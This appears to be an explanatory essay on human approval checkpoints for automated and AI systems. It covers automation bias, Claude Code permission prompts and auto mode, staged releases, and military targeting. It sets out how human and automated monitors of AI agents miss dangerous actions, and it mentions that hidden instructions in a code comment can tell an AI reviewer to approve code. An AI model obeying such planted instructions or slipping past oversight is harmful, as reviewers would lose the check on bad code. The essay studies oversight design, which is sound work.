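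Two years later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a much broader understanding between President Trump and Xi, who had just met in Shenzhen. He told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by "SI", or superintelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. He also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

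If humans must be involved in every military decision that AI makes, a ship's gun in automatic mode might break the agreement, unless switching it on counts as involvement. If the rule covers only the launch of major operations, a president who orders an invasion has complied, and autonomous drones could then choose every target.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding did not appear in any of the leaders' written statements released after the talks, so those statements don't show which version they meant. Neither government is known to have announced a way to verify it. Verification would be difficult anyway, since a weapon can look the same from outside whether or not it waits for approval. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders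 under the pressure of war could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

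## Why do people approve without checking?

A commander who accepts whatever a machine recommends still presses the approval button each time, so her log looks the same as a careful officer's. People who approve like this are often competent and want to do the job well, but several things can stop them from checking.

| Cause | What it looks like at the bank |
|---|---|
| Rare faults | The last 200 changes were fine, so the reviewer skims this one |
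| Automation bias | The pipeline reports a pass, and she believes it over a line of code that looks wrong |
| Loss of skill | She no longer writes interest code herself and doesn't recognise a mistake in it |
| No independent information | She sees only the pipeline's summary, which would look the same if the code were wrong |
| Pressure to keep up | Twelve changes are waiting, and her manager counts how many she clears |

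A reviewer can have several of these problems at once, and fixing one may not fix another. For example, an extra hour won't help a reviewer who sees only the pipeline's summary.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a Canadian cancer radiation machine whose safety depended heavily on software. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died from their injuries. The standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner.

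The machine had a kind of checkpoint. When the software detected certain problems, it paused the treatment, displayed a message and waited for the operator, who could press P for "proceed" up to five times before the machine required a full reset. Many messages showed only the word "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual didn't explain. A therapist at one clinic reported that the machine had about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Another operator testified that she had become insensitive to the messages because most had nothing to do with patient safety. She had also understood from her training that overdosing a patient was virtually impossible.

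In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays when she wanted an electron beam, and quickly corrected it. Because of a software fault, the quick correction left the beam at the much higher strength used for X-rays. The machine fired, stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a reading indicating that the patient had received only a small fraction of his dose. She pressed P to proceed, and it fired again as the patient was trying to get up. She couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He died five months later.

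Habit explains only part of this accident. According to the display, the patient had received too little radiation, so even an alert operator had a reason to continue. Refusing would have spared him the second dose, but the machine had already given him the first before it prompted her. Three weeks later, the same fault injured another patient at the same centre, who also died. This time the intercom worked, and the operator heard him and ran in. She and the hospital's physicist then worked out how to reproduce the fault, which helped to protect later patients.

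### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automating a job can leave its human supervisor less able to do it. She cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An operator who rarely runs the process by hand also loses skill and the knowledge of the process that comes from practice. When she has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual.

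Bainbridge also argued that people asked to check a computer's decisions often can't follow each one in real time, because designers installed the computer to weigh more information than a person can, and to do so faster. They can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

Suppose the bank's reviewer sees ten changes a day and one in 50 is harmful. She meets a harmful change about once a week. If better tests cut the rate to one in 5,000, she meets one about every two years and has little practice at recognising it. The bank is still much safer. If she caught half the harmful changes before, one change in 100 did harm. With the better tests, only one in 5,000 would do harm even if she caught none. The better tests are therefore worth having, although the bank should not rely on her to catch what they miss.

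Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants and aircraft. The reviewer at the bank can keep her skills by writing interest code herself, although she will write less of it if AI tools write most of it.

### Experiments on automation bias

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flying task with and without a computer that gave them instructions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes the same kind of experiment in detail. In that experiment, eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told them that the gauges were always right but the aid sometimes wasn't.

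| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed an event that the aid failed to announce | 41% | 3% |
| Followed an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted | 65% | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 89 | 84 |

The students thought the aid missed more events than it did. On average they guessed that it announced about 81 per cent of them, when it actually announced 94 per cent. They relied on it anyway, and those who felt it had taken responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds. But the students with the aid still did better overall than those without it. Automation bias can be worth accepting if the new errors are no more serious than the ones the aid prevents.

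Professional pilots made the same mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs to check. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, although they later said the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

In a second experiment, Skitka's group tested 144 students, alone or in pairs. The group found no measurable effect from telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions, adding the word "Verify" to each instruction, or adding a second person. The last result is discouraging for rules that require two people, but the second student also had multiplication problems to solve and couldn't press the buttons. Two people who each had to approve separately might do better.

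In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave a security task to 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly too reluctant to take its advice. Those with a little experience relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

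A short introduction to AI might therefore make a reviewer too trusting, but the study compared different people and didn't test the same people before and after a course. The participants were also members of the public answering a survey. Horowitz and Kahn argue that there is no reason to expect military staff to approach this task differently, but survey participants don't have to worry that a wrong answer will cause real harm.

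Specialists also rely too much on automated advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when a supposed AI system gave wrong advice. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The paper also cites a 2022 experiment in which recruiters given better AI read CVs less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters given deliberately imperfect AI, much as Bainbridge would have predicted.

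### When the reviewer makes the result worse

Requiring approval makes sense as protection against errors only if a person and a machine together do better than the machine alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

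On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit that lets researchers compare results from different tasks. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. When the AI was better alone, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI's own. When the person was better alone, the combination did 0.46 better than the person alone.

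In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy and the AI with 73 per cent. Together they reached 69 per cent, which was worse than the AI alone. On identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent and the AI 73, and together they reached 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

These averages can hide how serious each error is, which matters most at a checkpoint. An operator who wrongly refuses ten harmless recommendations and stops one shot at an airliner has made the system less accurate, but she may be well worth having. Most of the experiments also involved older kinds of AI than the chatbots and coding agents of 2026.

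The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026). They covered 420 papers, nearly all of them new, and found the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The comparison with AI alone uses only 171 of the 1,955 results.

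### What users of AI agents approve

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the American company Anthropic, can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts. The company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 per cent.

As with the boards that approve software changes, a high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 per cent of commands. But Anthropic also ran an experiment that directly measured how often people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of a normal permission prompt.

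Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the dangerous command. Testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Some of that decline may be because testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and so make up more of the later group.

Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because even early in a session more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command. The testers weren't protecting their own files, and perhaps they thought nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Developers working on their own projects might take more care. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check in a product it sells.

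The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work. A plan may be easier to judge than a string of technical commands because it is one document about something the user wants. But the rates for plans and commands measure different things, as a user may reject a safe plan just because she prefers another design.

Some people avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can delete files or send data elsewhere.

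### A reviewer with limited capacity

If each prompt makes the reviewer slightly less careful, asking her to review more actions could let more dangerous ones through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this effect. In one version of the simulation, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in her first 25 reviews. After that, her chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, until it levels off at 20 per cent at the 65th.

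Turan applied this to 125 actions a coding agent might take, 83 of which were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Software first scored each action's risk, and the simulation varied how many actions went to the reviewer.

| Share of actions sent to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that got through |
|---|---|
| 64% (the best setting) | 42% |
| 100% | 57% |

At the best setting, the reviewer received the 80 highest-scoring actions and the other 45 ran without approval. Some of those 45 were dangerous, and the 42 per cent includes them. When she received all 125, her catch rate had already fallen to 20 per cent by the time roughly the last 60 reached her. The extra requests had used up attention she needed for other actions.

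The simulation used no human reviewers, and Turan chose the fatigue curve without fitting it to real people. The result depends on that choice, because if the reviewer never tired, the safest policy would be to send her everything. Turan also assumed that she is perfect when fresh, while Anthropic's testers caught about 17 per cent early on. The set of actions was deliberately difficult, so 64 per cent is not a suitable target. The model does show that asking about everything can be the less safe policy if reviewers tire quickly enough.

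### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues make a broader claim about AI agents, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. An agent produces plans, commands and results faster than its user can examine them.
2. When decisions are routine, people fall back on quick, automatic judgement and approve without much thought.
3. Because the agent does the work, the user gets less practice and loses track of the details. Errors become harder for her to recognise.
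4. If developers treat approvals as signs of success when they train the next model, they may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim.

The second step fits the Anthropic experiment. For the third, Mitchell and colleagues cite experienced developers who felt distant from the code they had to review and assumed that code which passed its tests was correct. They also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Essay writing is different from approving commands, so a better test would track how often the same agent users catch problems over many months. The fourth step is a possible feedback loop, which they don't claim to have measured.

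The slogan also combines two problems, fatigue and loss of skill. Approving hundreds of requests may tire a reviewer, but her skills fade because she has stopped doing the work. If the bank's programmers let an agent write all the code that calculates interest, they would lose practice whether or not they approved each change. Removing the approval step would spare them the tiring requests but would not restore their skill.

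One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent acts on the user's authority. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt.

There is some evidence that users adapt, though. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual. They seem to be shifting from approving each step to supervising the agent, saving their attention for the moments that worry them. This doesn't establish whether they interrupt at the right moments.

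Another objection is that agents could explain themselves better. Mitchell and colleagues answer that explanations can be wrong and can make people trust a bad answer more. The evidence is mixed. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that explained its output, but the studies that included explanations may have differed from the others in other ways too.

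### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza for bombing. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mostly confirming that the person was a man. Abraham also reported that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, and that superiors kept pressing for more targets.

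The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the army's own rules. That requirement doesn't show how long officers spent verifying each target, and the 20-second figure comes from anonymous testimony that no public records confirm.

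If the account is accurate, the check could have caught very few mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 marked people were not militants, and 5 of those 100 were women. Confirming that each target was a man would stop 5 wrong attacks and allow the other 95. One officer could check all 1,000 in less than six hours, while the half-hour reviews described earlier would take 500 hours.

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the greatest dangers of military AI come from how people work with machines, above all from relying on them too much. That fits the Patriot crews of 2003, who trusted a wrong classification, better than it fits the Lavender account. If the officers in that account knew that one name in ten was wrong and had orders to move quickly, they approved names because their commanders had decided to accept the errors, not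 because they trusted the machine too much. Training the officers about automation bias wouldn't have changed their commanders' decision.

### Would better conditions fix it?

Supporters of checkpoints can answer that people who check poorly should be given better conditions. If an officer misses errors because he has only 20 seconds, he needs more time. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita studied Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and American air defences in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024). They similarly argue that organisations can reduce automation bias through training, design and better processes.

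The experiments partly support this. In Skitka's second study, the most effective change was teaching students how automation misleads people before they began. Those students followed an average of 2.59 of the 6 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. That is about a third fewer, but they still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions and missed just as many unannounced events as everyone else.

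Reviewing under better conditions also takes longer. In the earlier example, review cost the bank £300 per change and broke even at a catch rate of 15 per cent. At the 13.6 per cent that Anthropic's testers managed, review would prevent only £272 of losses per change, so the bank would be slightly better off without it. A more careful review would cost more than £300, so better conditions would help the bank only if they raised the catch rate enough to cover the cost of the extra delay.

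This reply works best when reviewers lack information or when managers create the pressure. The Therac-25's manufacturer could have explained the machine's error messages, and a commander planning air strikes can add reviewers, but a ship's captain under missile attack can't. The reply works less well for rare faults, because reviewers have fewer faults to find as the machine improves.

The reply also doesn't justify keeping a bad checkpoint until conditions improve, because other people may take less care when they believe somebody is checking. Suppose the bank's programmers test less thoroughly because a colleague will review their work, and the share of harmful changes rises from 2 to 3 per cent. If she catches 13.6 per cent of those, about 2.6 per cent of all changes will still reach customers and do harm, compared with 2 per cent if the bank had no review.

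## How can a checkpoint take less time and still check?

A bank that wants faster releases can let most changes go ahead and save its reviewer's time for the few that need review. Most ways of doing this remove some protection along with the delay, so the bank needs something to replace that protection, such as a quick way to undo mistakes.

### Sorting actions by risk

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe an "approval gate" for AI agents. Software blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, lets through anything on a list of low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. Where an action belongs depends on how much damage it could do and whether anyone could undo it. An agent working for the bank might have rules like these:

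| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Little damage if wrong** | Correct a help page: runs freely | Email a customer a routine reminder: runs, and someone reviews it later |
| **Great damage if wrong** | Change the interest code: goes to a few accounts first | Delete customer records: waits for approval |

Only the deletion has to wait. But the rules can put a harmful action in the wrong group, and then nobody reviews it in time. An agent can also do harm through steps that each look safe, for example by copying customer records to a temporary folder and later publishing the folder.

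Huang and Zhou therefore add limits on the damage any action can do, such as blocked network access and spending caps. An agent without network access can't publish the folder, even if the sorting rules miss that action, but it also can't download a library it needs. Anthropic calls this kind of isolation, known as a sandbox, safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

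### One hundred actions a day

Suppose the bank's agents propose 100 actions at random times over an eight-hour day, and one reviewer needs an average of three minutes for each. If she has to approve all 100, the earlier queueing formula gives an average wait of 8 minutes.

Now suppose 80 actions run freely, 15 run immediately but are reviewed by her in a batch at the end of the day, and 5 wait for approval.

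| Arrangement | Reviewer's time | Total waiting time for the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Approve all 100 | 5 hours | 13 hours 20 minutes |
| 80 free, 15 reviewed afterwards, 5 approved | 1 hour | About 16 minutes |
| The same, but the 15 wait for the batch | 1 hour | About 60 hours |

In the last row, the 15 actions can't run until the end of the day, so they wait an average of four hours each, and the total is far worse than with approval of everything. If she reviews them after they run, they don't have to wait, but a mistake stands for about four hours before she finds it. A batch therefore suits actions that the bank can still undo in the evening, or that nobody needs until the next day.

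Sorting can also catch more harmful actions than approving everything, if it sends enough of them to her. Suppose her catch rate falls as the testers' did in Anthropic's experiment, from 17 per cent for her first 50 requests to 5 per cent for the rest. If she has to approve everything, she catches 11 per cent overall. If she still caught only 17 per cent of the harmful actions among the five, the sorting would have to send her at least 65 per cent of all harmful actions to do as well. If she used some of the four hours saved to examine the five properly, and caught half, 22 per cent would be enough. (This leaves out anything she finds in the batch.)

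### Permission in advance

Pre-authorisation removes the wait for the actions it covers. The bank's deployment policy might let the pipeline release any change that touches only help pages and passes every test, during hours when an engineer is at work to fix problems. A manager approves the policy once and is accountable for it.

Armed forces do something similar through rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force. An air-defence crew usually also has a weapons control status. Under "weapons free", the crew may fire at anything they haven't identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a direct order. A commander can limit the status to one area and a few hours.

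The limits on area and time matter because the commander's information goes out of date. Suppose she allows free fire in a sector because no friendly flights are due there, but there is a 1 per cent chance each hour that one enters unannounced. A one-hour permission carries a 1 per cent risk that this happens while it is in force, and a 24-hour permission carries a 21 per cent risk.

People also tend to write permissions that are too broad. Claude Code users can list shell commands that the agent may run without asking, and Anthropic says almost half of active command-line users had done so by June 2026. Many had allowed anything written in Python, for example, which is nearly the same as allowing every command. Anthropic's automated check now ignores such rules while it is running. The bank could also make its permissions expire every few months, so someone has to reread them.

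### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the bank tries new code on a small part of the live system instead of relying on somebody to find the faults beforehand. It might apply the new interest code to 1 per cent of accounts, watch for errors for an hour, then extend it to 10 per cent and finally to all of them. If errors jump, the pipeline automatically restores the old version. Engineers call the first group a canary, after the birds miners took underground to warn them of gas.

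On 19 July 2024, an update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to its sensor, a program that watches a computer for attacks. The sensor supplied 20 values for comparison, but the update made it check a 21st. When the sensor tried to read past the end of the list, the whole computer crashed because part of the sensor runs in the core of Windows.

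The fault had already passed several checks. Earlier updates and the company's tests accepted any value in the 21st position, so the sensor never had to read it. An automatic validator then approved the new update because it wrongly assumed that the sensor supplied 21 values. A human approver would probably have missed this too, unless she knew how many values the sensor supplied. A staged release would have exposed the fault without anyone understanding it, because the first computers to receive the update would have crashed. If CrowdStrike had begun with 0.1 per cent of those 8.5 million machines, about 8,500 would have failed.

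CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. But the faulty update was a faster type, meant to help customers detect new attacks. Updates of that type hadn't gone through the same internal tests and reviews, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't repair the computers stuck in a crash. Technicians had to fix many of them by hand, and it took about ten days to get roughly 99 per cent of sensors back online. An automatic rollback helps little if the failure stops the machine from receiving it.

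CrowdStrike now sends these updates through canary tests and then to widening groups of customers, called rings. It watches each ring before moving to the next and withdraws the update if it finds problems. Customers can also choose when and where to install updates. VentureBeat reports that sensors now also switch themselves to a safe mode if they keep crashing. This addresses the failed recovery as well as the faulty release.

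If a staged release has three one-hour pauses, the last customers get protection against a new attack three hours late. Staged release can also miss rare or slow faults. If a fault affects one computer in 1,000, a first ring of 100 has only about a 10 per cent chance of showing it, while a ring of 5,000 has a 99 per cent chance. An hour of watching also won't reveal an error in the bank's code that appears only when it charges interest at the end of the month. The colleague's review is still useful for that kind of change.

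### Veto windows

With a veto window, level 6 on the ten-level scale, the system announces an action and goes ahead after a set time unless somebody objects. Gmail, for example, can hold an email for up to 30 seconds so the sender can cancel it. Unlike an approval step, a veto window puts a firm limit on the delay.

Suppose the bank's pipeline gives engineers 30 minutes to stop a release. An engineer who checks the announcements at random times, every ten minutes on average, will see about 95 per cent of them in time. If she gets busy and checks only once an hour on average, she will see about 39 per cent. If releases needed her approval, her workload would delay them. With a veto window, they go out on time whether or not she has looked, so her colleagues may not notice that she has stopped looking.

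A veto window therefore makes most sense when a missed objection is easy to correct. The bank can shorten the wait further by letting the engineer approve a release early once she has read it. It should also record which announcements anyone opened, because otherwise it can't tell whether an engineer who didn't object had read the announcement or was on holiday.

### Automatic pauses

Stock exchanges let most trades happen without approval but stop all trading when prices fall far enough. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent, except near the end of the day. At 20 per cent, the market closes until the next day. These "circuit breakers" halted trading four times in March 2020.

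A useful pause can be very short. On 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell sharply within minutes, an automatic rule stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and then began to recover. The pause was too short for a person to review the market, but it gave buyers time to return.

The trigger can also cause the behaviour it is meant to prevent. China introduced circuit breakers in January 2016, and they closed its stock markets early on two of the first four trading days. Regulators suspended the rule almost immediately. A common explanation for the closures is that investors rushed to sell before a halt locked them in, which pushed prices towards the limit.

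AI agents can have a similar trigger. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated check reviews the agent's actions. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer alternative. According to Anthropic, if the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the system goes back to asking the user for approval. The user gets few prompts in an ordinary session and more when something seems to be going wrong.

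An automatic pause can't undo what happened before the trigger, and it works only if the harm shows up in something the system measures. A jump in failed payments could stop the bank's releases within a minute, but a leaked customer file wouldn't trigger the pause because it wouldn't change the number of failed payments.

### Requests that expire

Besanson's purchasing agent treats an unanswered order as denied, which engineers call failing closed. This stops old requests from piling up and lets the agent work on other tasks, though it doesn't make answers come faster.

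Expiry also prevents an old approval from covering later changes. The bank could cancel an approval if the programmer later edits the code, and GitHub, a widely used site for storing and reviewing code, has a setting for this. Otherwise, a dishonest programmer could get approval for a harmless version and then add the theft.

The drawback is that sound requests expire too. If the only approver takes an hour for lunch and requests last ten minutes, everything that arrives in the first 50 minutes will be refused unless somebody covers for her. Approving expired requests by default would be quicker, but an attacker could then send hundreds of harmless requests to keep her busy until a harmful one went through. If the system refuses expired requests, the same flood can still block useful work, but it can't get anything approved.

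### What the approver sees

A better display can shorten a review without exempting any action from it. The colleague at the bank now spends ten minutes working out from the code what a change does. Instead, a separate program could calculate what the old and new versions would charge 20 sample customers and show the results next to the bank's published terms. If the new code started charging interest on the wrong day, she might see it in two minutes.

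A reviewer's evidence should come from a source other than the agent requesting approval. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers chose at random which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86 per cent of the time. Because the choice was random, the quality of the agent's advice can't explain this level of agreement. The analysts' decisions may still have been acceptable, since judgement calls can have more than one reasonable answer. But a reviewer who follows the agent this often provides little independent protection.

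It would help if the colleague recorded her own view of the 20 results before seeing the agent's recommendation. The agent shouldn't choose the sample customers, because it could leave out the unusual accounts where its code fails. Even a good sample will miss some errors, so she should still read the code for the riskiest changes.

### How people supervise AI agents now

Several companies that make agents or agent-building tools already use tiered checks. OpenAI's browser agent Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Amazon's tools for building agents let the user either confirm an action or take it over and change its details. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority advises organisations to require approval for high-stakes or irreversible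 actions, unusual behaviour and anything beyond limits the user has set.

Some developers also propose relaxing approval as an agent builds up a good record. This is sensible, but the record needs to be long, because an agent that does harm once in 100 actions still has a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 without doing any. A new version of the model or a new kind of task makes the old record less relevant.

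Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) quantifies the shift from approving each step to supervising the agent. It uses Claude Code data from late 2025 and early 2026, along with nearly a million actions by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
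| Turns in which the user interrupted Claude Code | 5% | About 9% |

A turn is the work an agent does between the user's instruction and the point where it stops. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the second row, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

Users who interrupt more may not be watching more closely. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and so has less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks. Many interruptions have nothing to do with safety. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical details or corrections, and another 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The median turn lasts only about 45 seconds, so a user who looks away for a minute can miss all of it.

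In the data from other companies' agents, only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible. If that is right, requiring approval only for those would interrupt fewer than one action in 100. But an AI model made these classifications, and it often couldn't see what happened to an action afterwards. People appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones, where mistakes may be harder to spot.

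Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but the evidence on approval fatigue also supports this conclusion.

### Should software review software?

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, would go further and remove human review from most software changes. The second claim in his argument is that having AI write code and people review it is "a dead end". He gives two reasons:

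1. AI-written code can look right and still contain subtle errors that a person reading it is unlikely to find. Checking properly takes so much effort that reviewers approve the code because it looks correct and passes its tests.
2. AI tools increase the amount of code, but people can't review any faster. The queue grows, and reviewers hurry to clear it.

He proposes that an independent AI agent review the code. People would step in only when the agent is uncertain or a change crosses a set risk threshold. They would still approve high-risk changes, new system designs, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable.

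The second reason is well supported, since reviewers at the software company that He and colleagues studied couldn't keep up with the extra code. The first is harder to judge, because Monperrus's paper presents no new data and its main source on what reviewers miss dates from 2015. The paper also relies on agents' scores at fixing known problems in public software, which is a different task from noticing problems that nobody has reported.

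The evidence is better for automated review of an agent's commands. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6 per cent. The check did just as well late in a session. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The main danger of having software review software is that both may make the same mistakes. Monperrus concedes that if related models write and review the code, the reviewer may miss the weaknesses the writer tends to produce. He suggests using several reviewers based on different models and requiring them to agree.

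How much this helps depends on how many errors all the models miss. Suppose each reviewer catches 80 per cent of ordinary errors, but every model misses the same 10 per cent of all errors.

| Number of AI reviewers | Errors missed if the models share none | Errors missed if they share 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 2 | 4% | 14% |
| 3 | 1% | 11% |

The last column stays at or above 10 per cent however many reviewers are added. The models are also least likely to flag the errors that remain, because none of them detects a problem. A rule that calls in a person only when the software is uncertain would therefore miss these errors.

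Adding a human reviewer to an automated check may stop few extra dangerous commands. In Anthropic's test, the automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of them (5 per cent). They had refused about 15 per cent of the commands that the check caught. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people often miss the same dangerous commands as the software. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

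AI reviewers also have a weakness that people don't. An attacker can hide instructions in a code comment that tell the reviewing agent to approve the code. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has fully solved this problem.

If the bank adopts his proposal, it should still send the colleague a random sample of the changes its AI reviewers have approved, and give her enough time to examine them. A sample of 20 a week wouldn't hold up the other changes. If she found errors, the bank would learn what the AI reviewers miss, which it can't learn from the cases they send her.

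## Does the case for checkpoints in software hold for weapons?

People who want a colleague to approve each change at the bank and people who want an officer to approve each strike usually rely on the same argument. It has five premises:

1. Some actions are irreversible.
2. A person can catch errors that the machine misses.
3. She has time to catch them before it is too late to act.
4. Her approval makes someone answerable for the result.
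5. The harm she prevents is greater than the cost of the delay.

The conclusion is that irreversible actions should wait for a person's approval. How well the premises hold differs between software and weapons:

| Premise | Software | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| The action is irreversible | True of a few actions, such as deleting records | True of every strike that kills |
| A person catches what the machine misses | Sometimes, if she knows the code | Sometimes, if she has her own view of the target |
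| She has time | Nearly always | Often for a planned strike, rarely against a fast missile |
| Someone is answerable | Usually, because her employer can question or dismiss her | Only if a commander or court is willing and able to act |
| The harm avoided exceeds the cost of delay | Depends on the change, and past releases give some idea | Depends on the target and on an enemy who adapts |

### Mistakes that nobody can take back

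If a staged release goes wrong, a bank can refund the first few customers affected, but an army that tried a new targeting program on 1 per cent of its targets would discover the program's errors after it had killed people.

Because a strike can't be undone, checking before one is more valuable than checking before a software release. But refusing to fire can also cause irreversible harm if it lets a missile hit a ship, while a bank that holds back a sound software change can nearly always release it the next day.

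It is also much harder to learn from strikes than from software releases. A large firm can compare thousands of similar releases, and its error logs often show a failure within hours. Suppose an army wanted to know whether officers' approval cut the share of mistaken strikes from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. It would need about 2,300 strikes with approval and 2,300 without, all of similar difficulty, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to find out whom each strike hit, often in places its investigators can't reach.

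### Would a machine make fewer mistakes?

People often misidentify targets. According to CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation, misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case, troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines could do better. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argues that robots will never be perfectly ethical in battle but could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He gives six reasons:

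- A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target.
- It can carry better sensors than human eyes and ears.
- It has no fear or anger to cloud its judgement.
- It needn't fit new information to what it already expects, as people did on the *Vincennes*.
- It can combine more information from more sources before firing.
- It could watch the soldiers around it and report their crimes.

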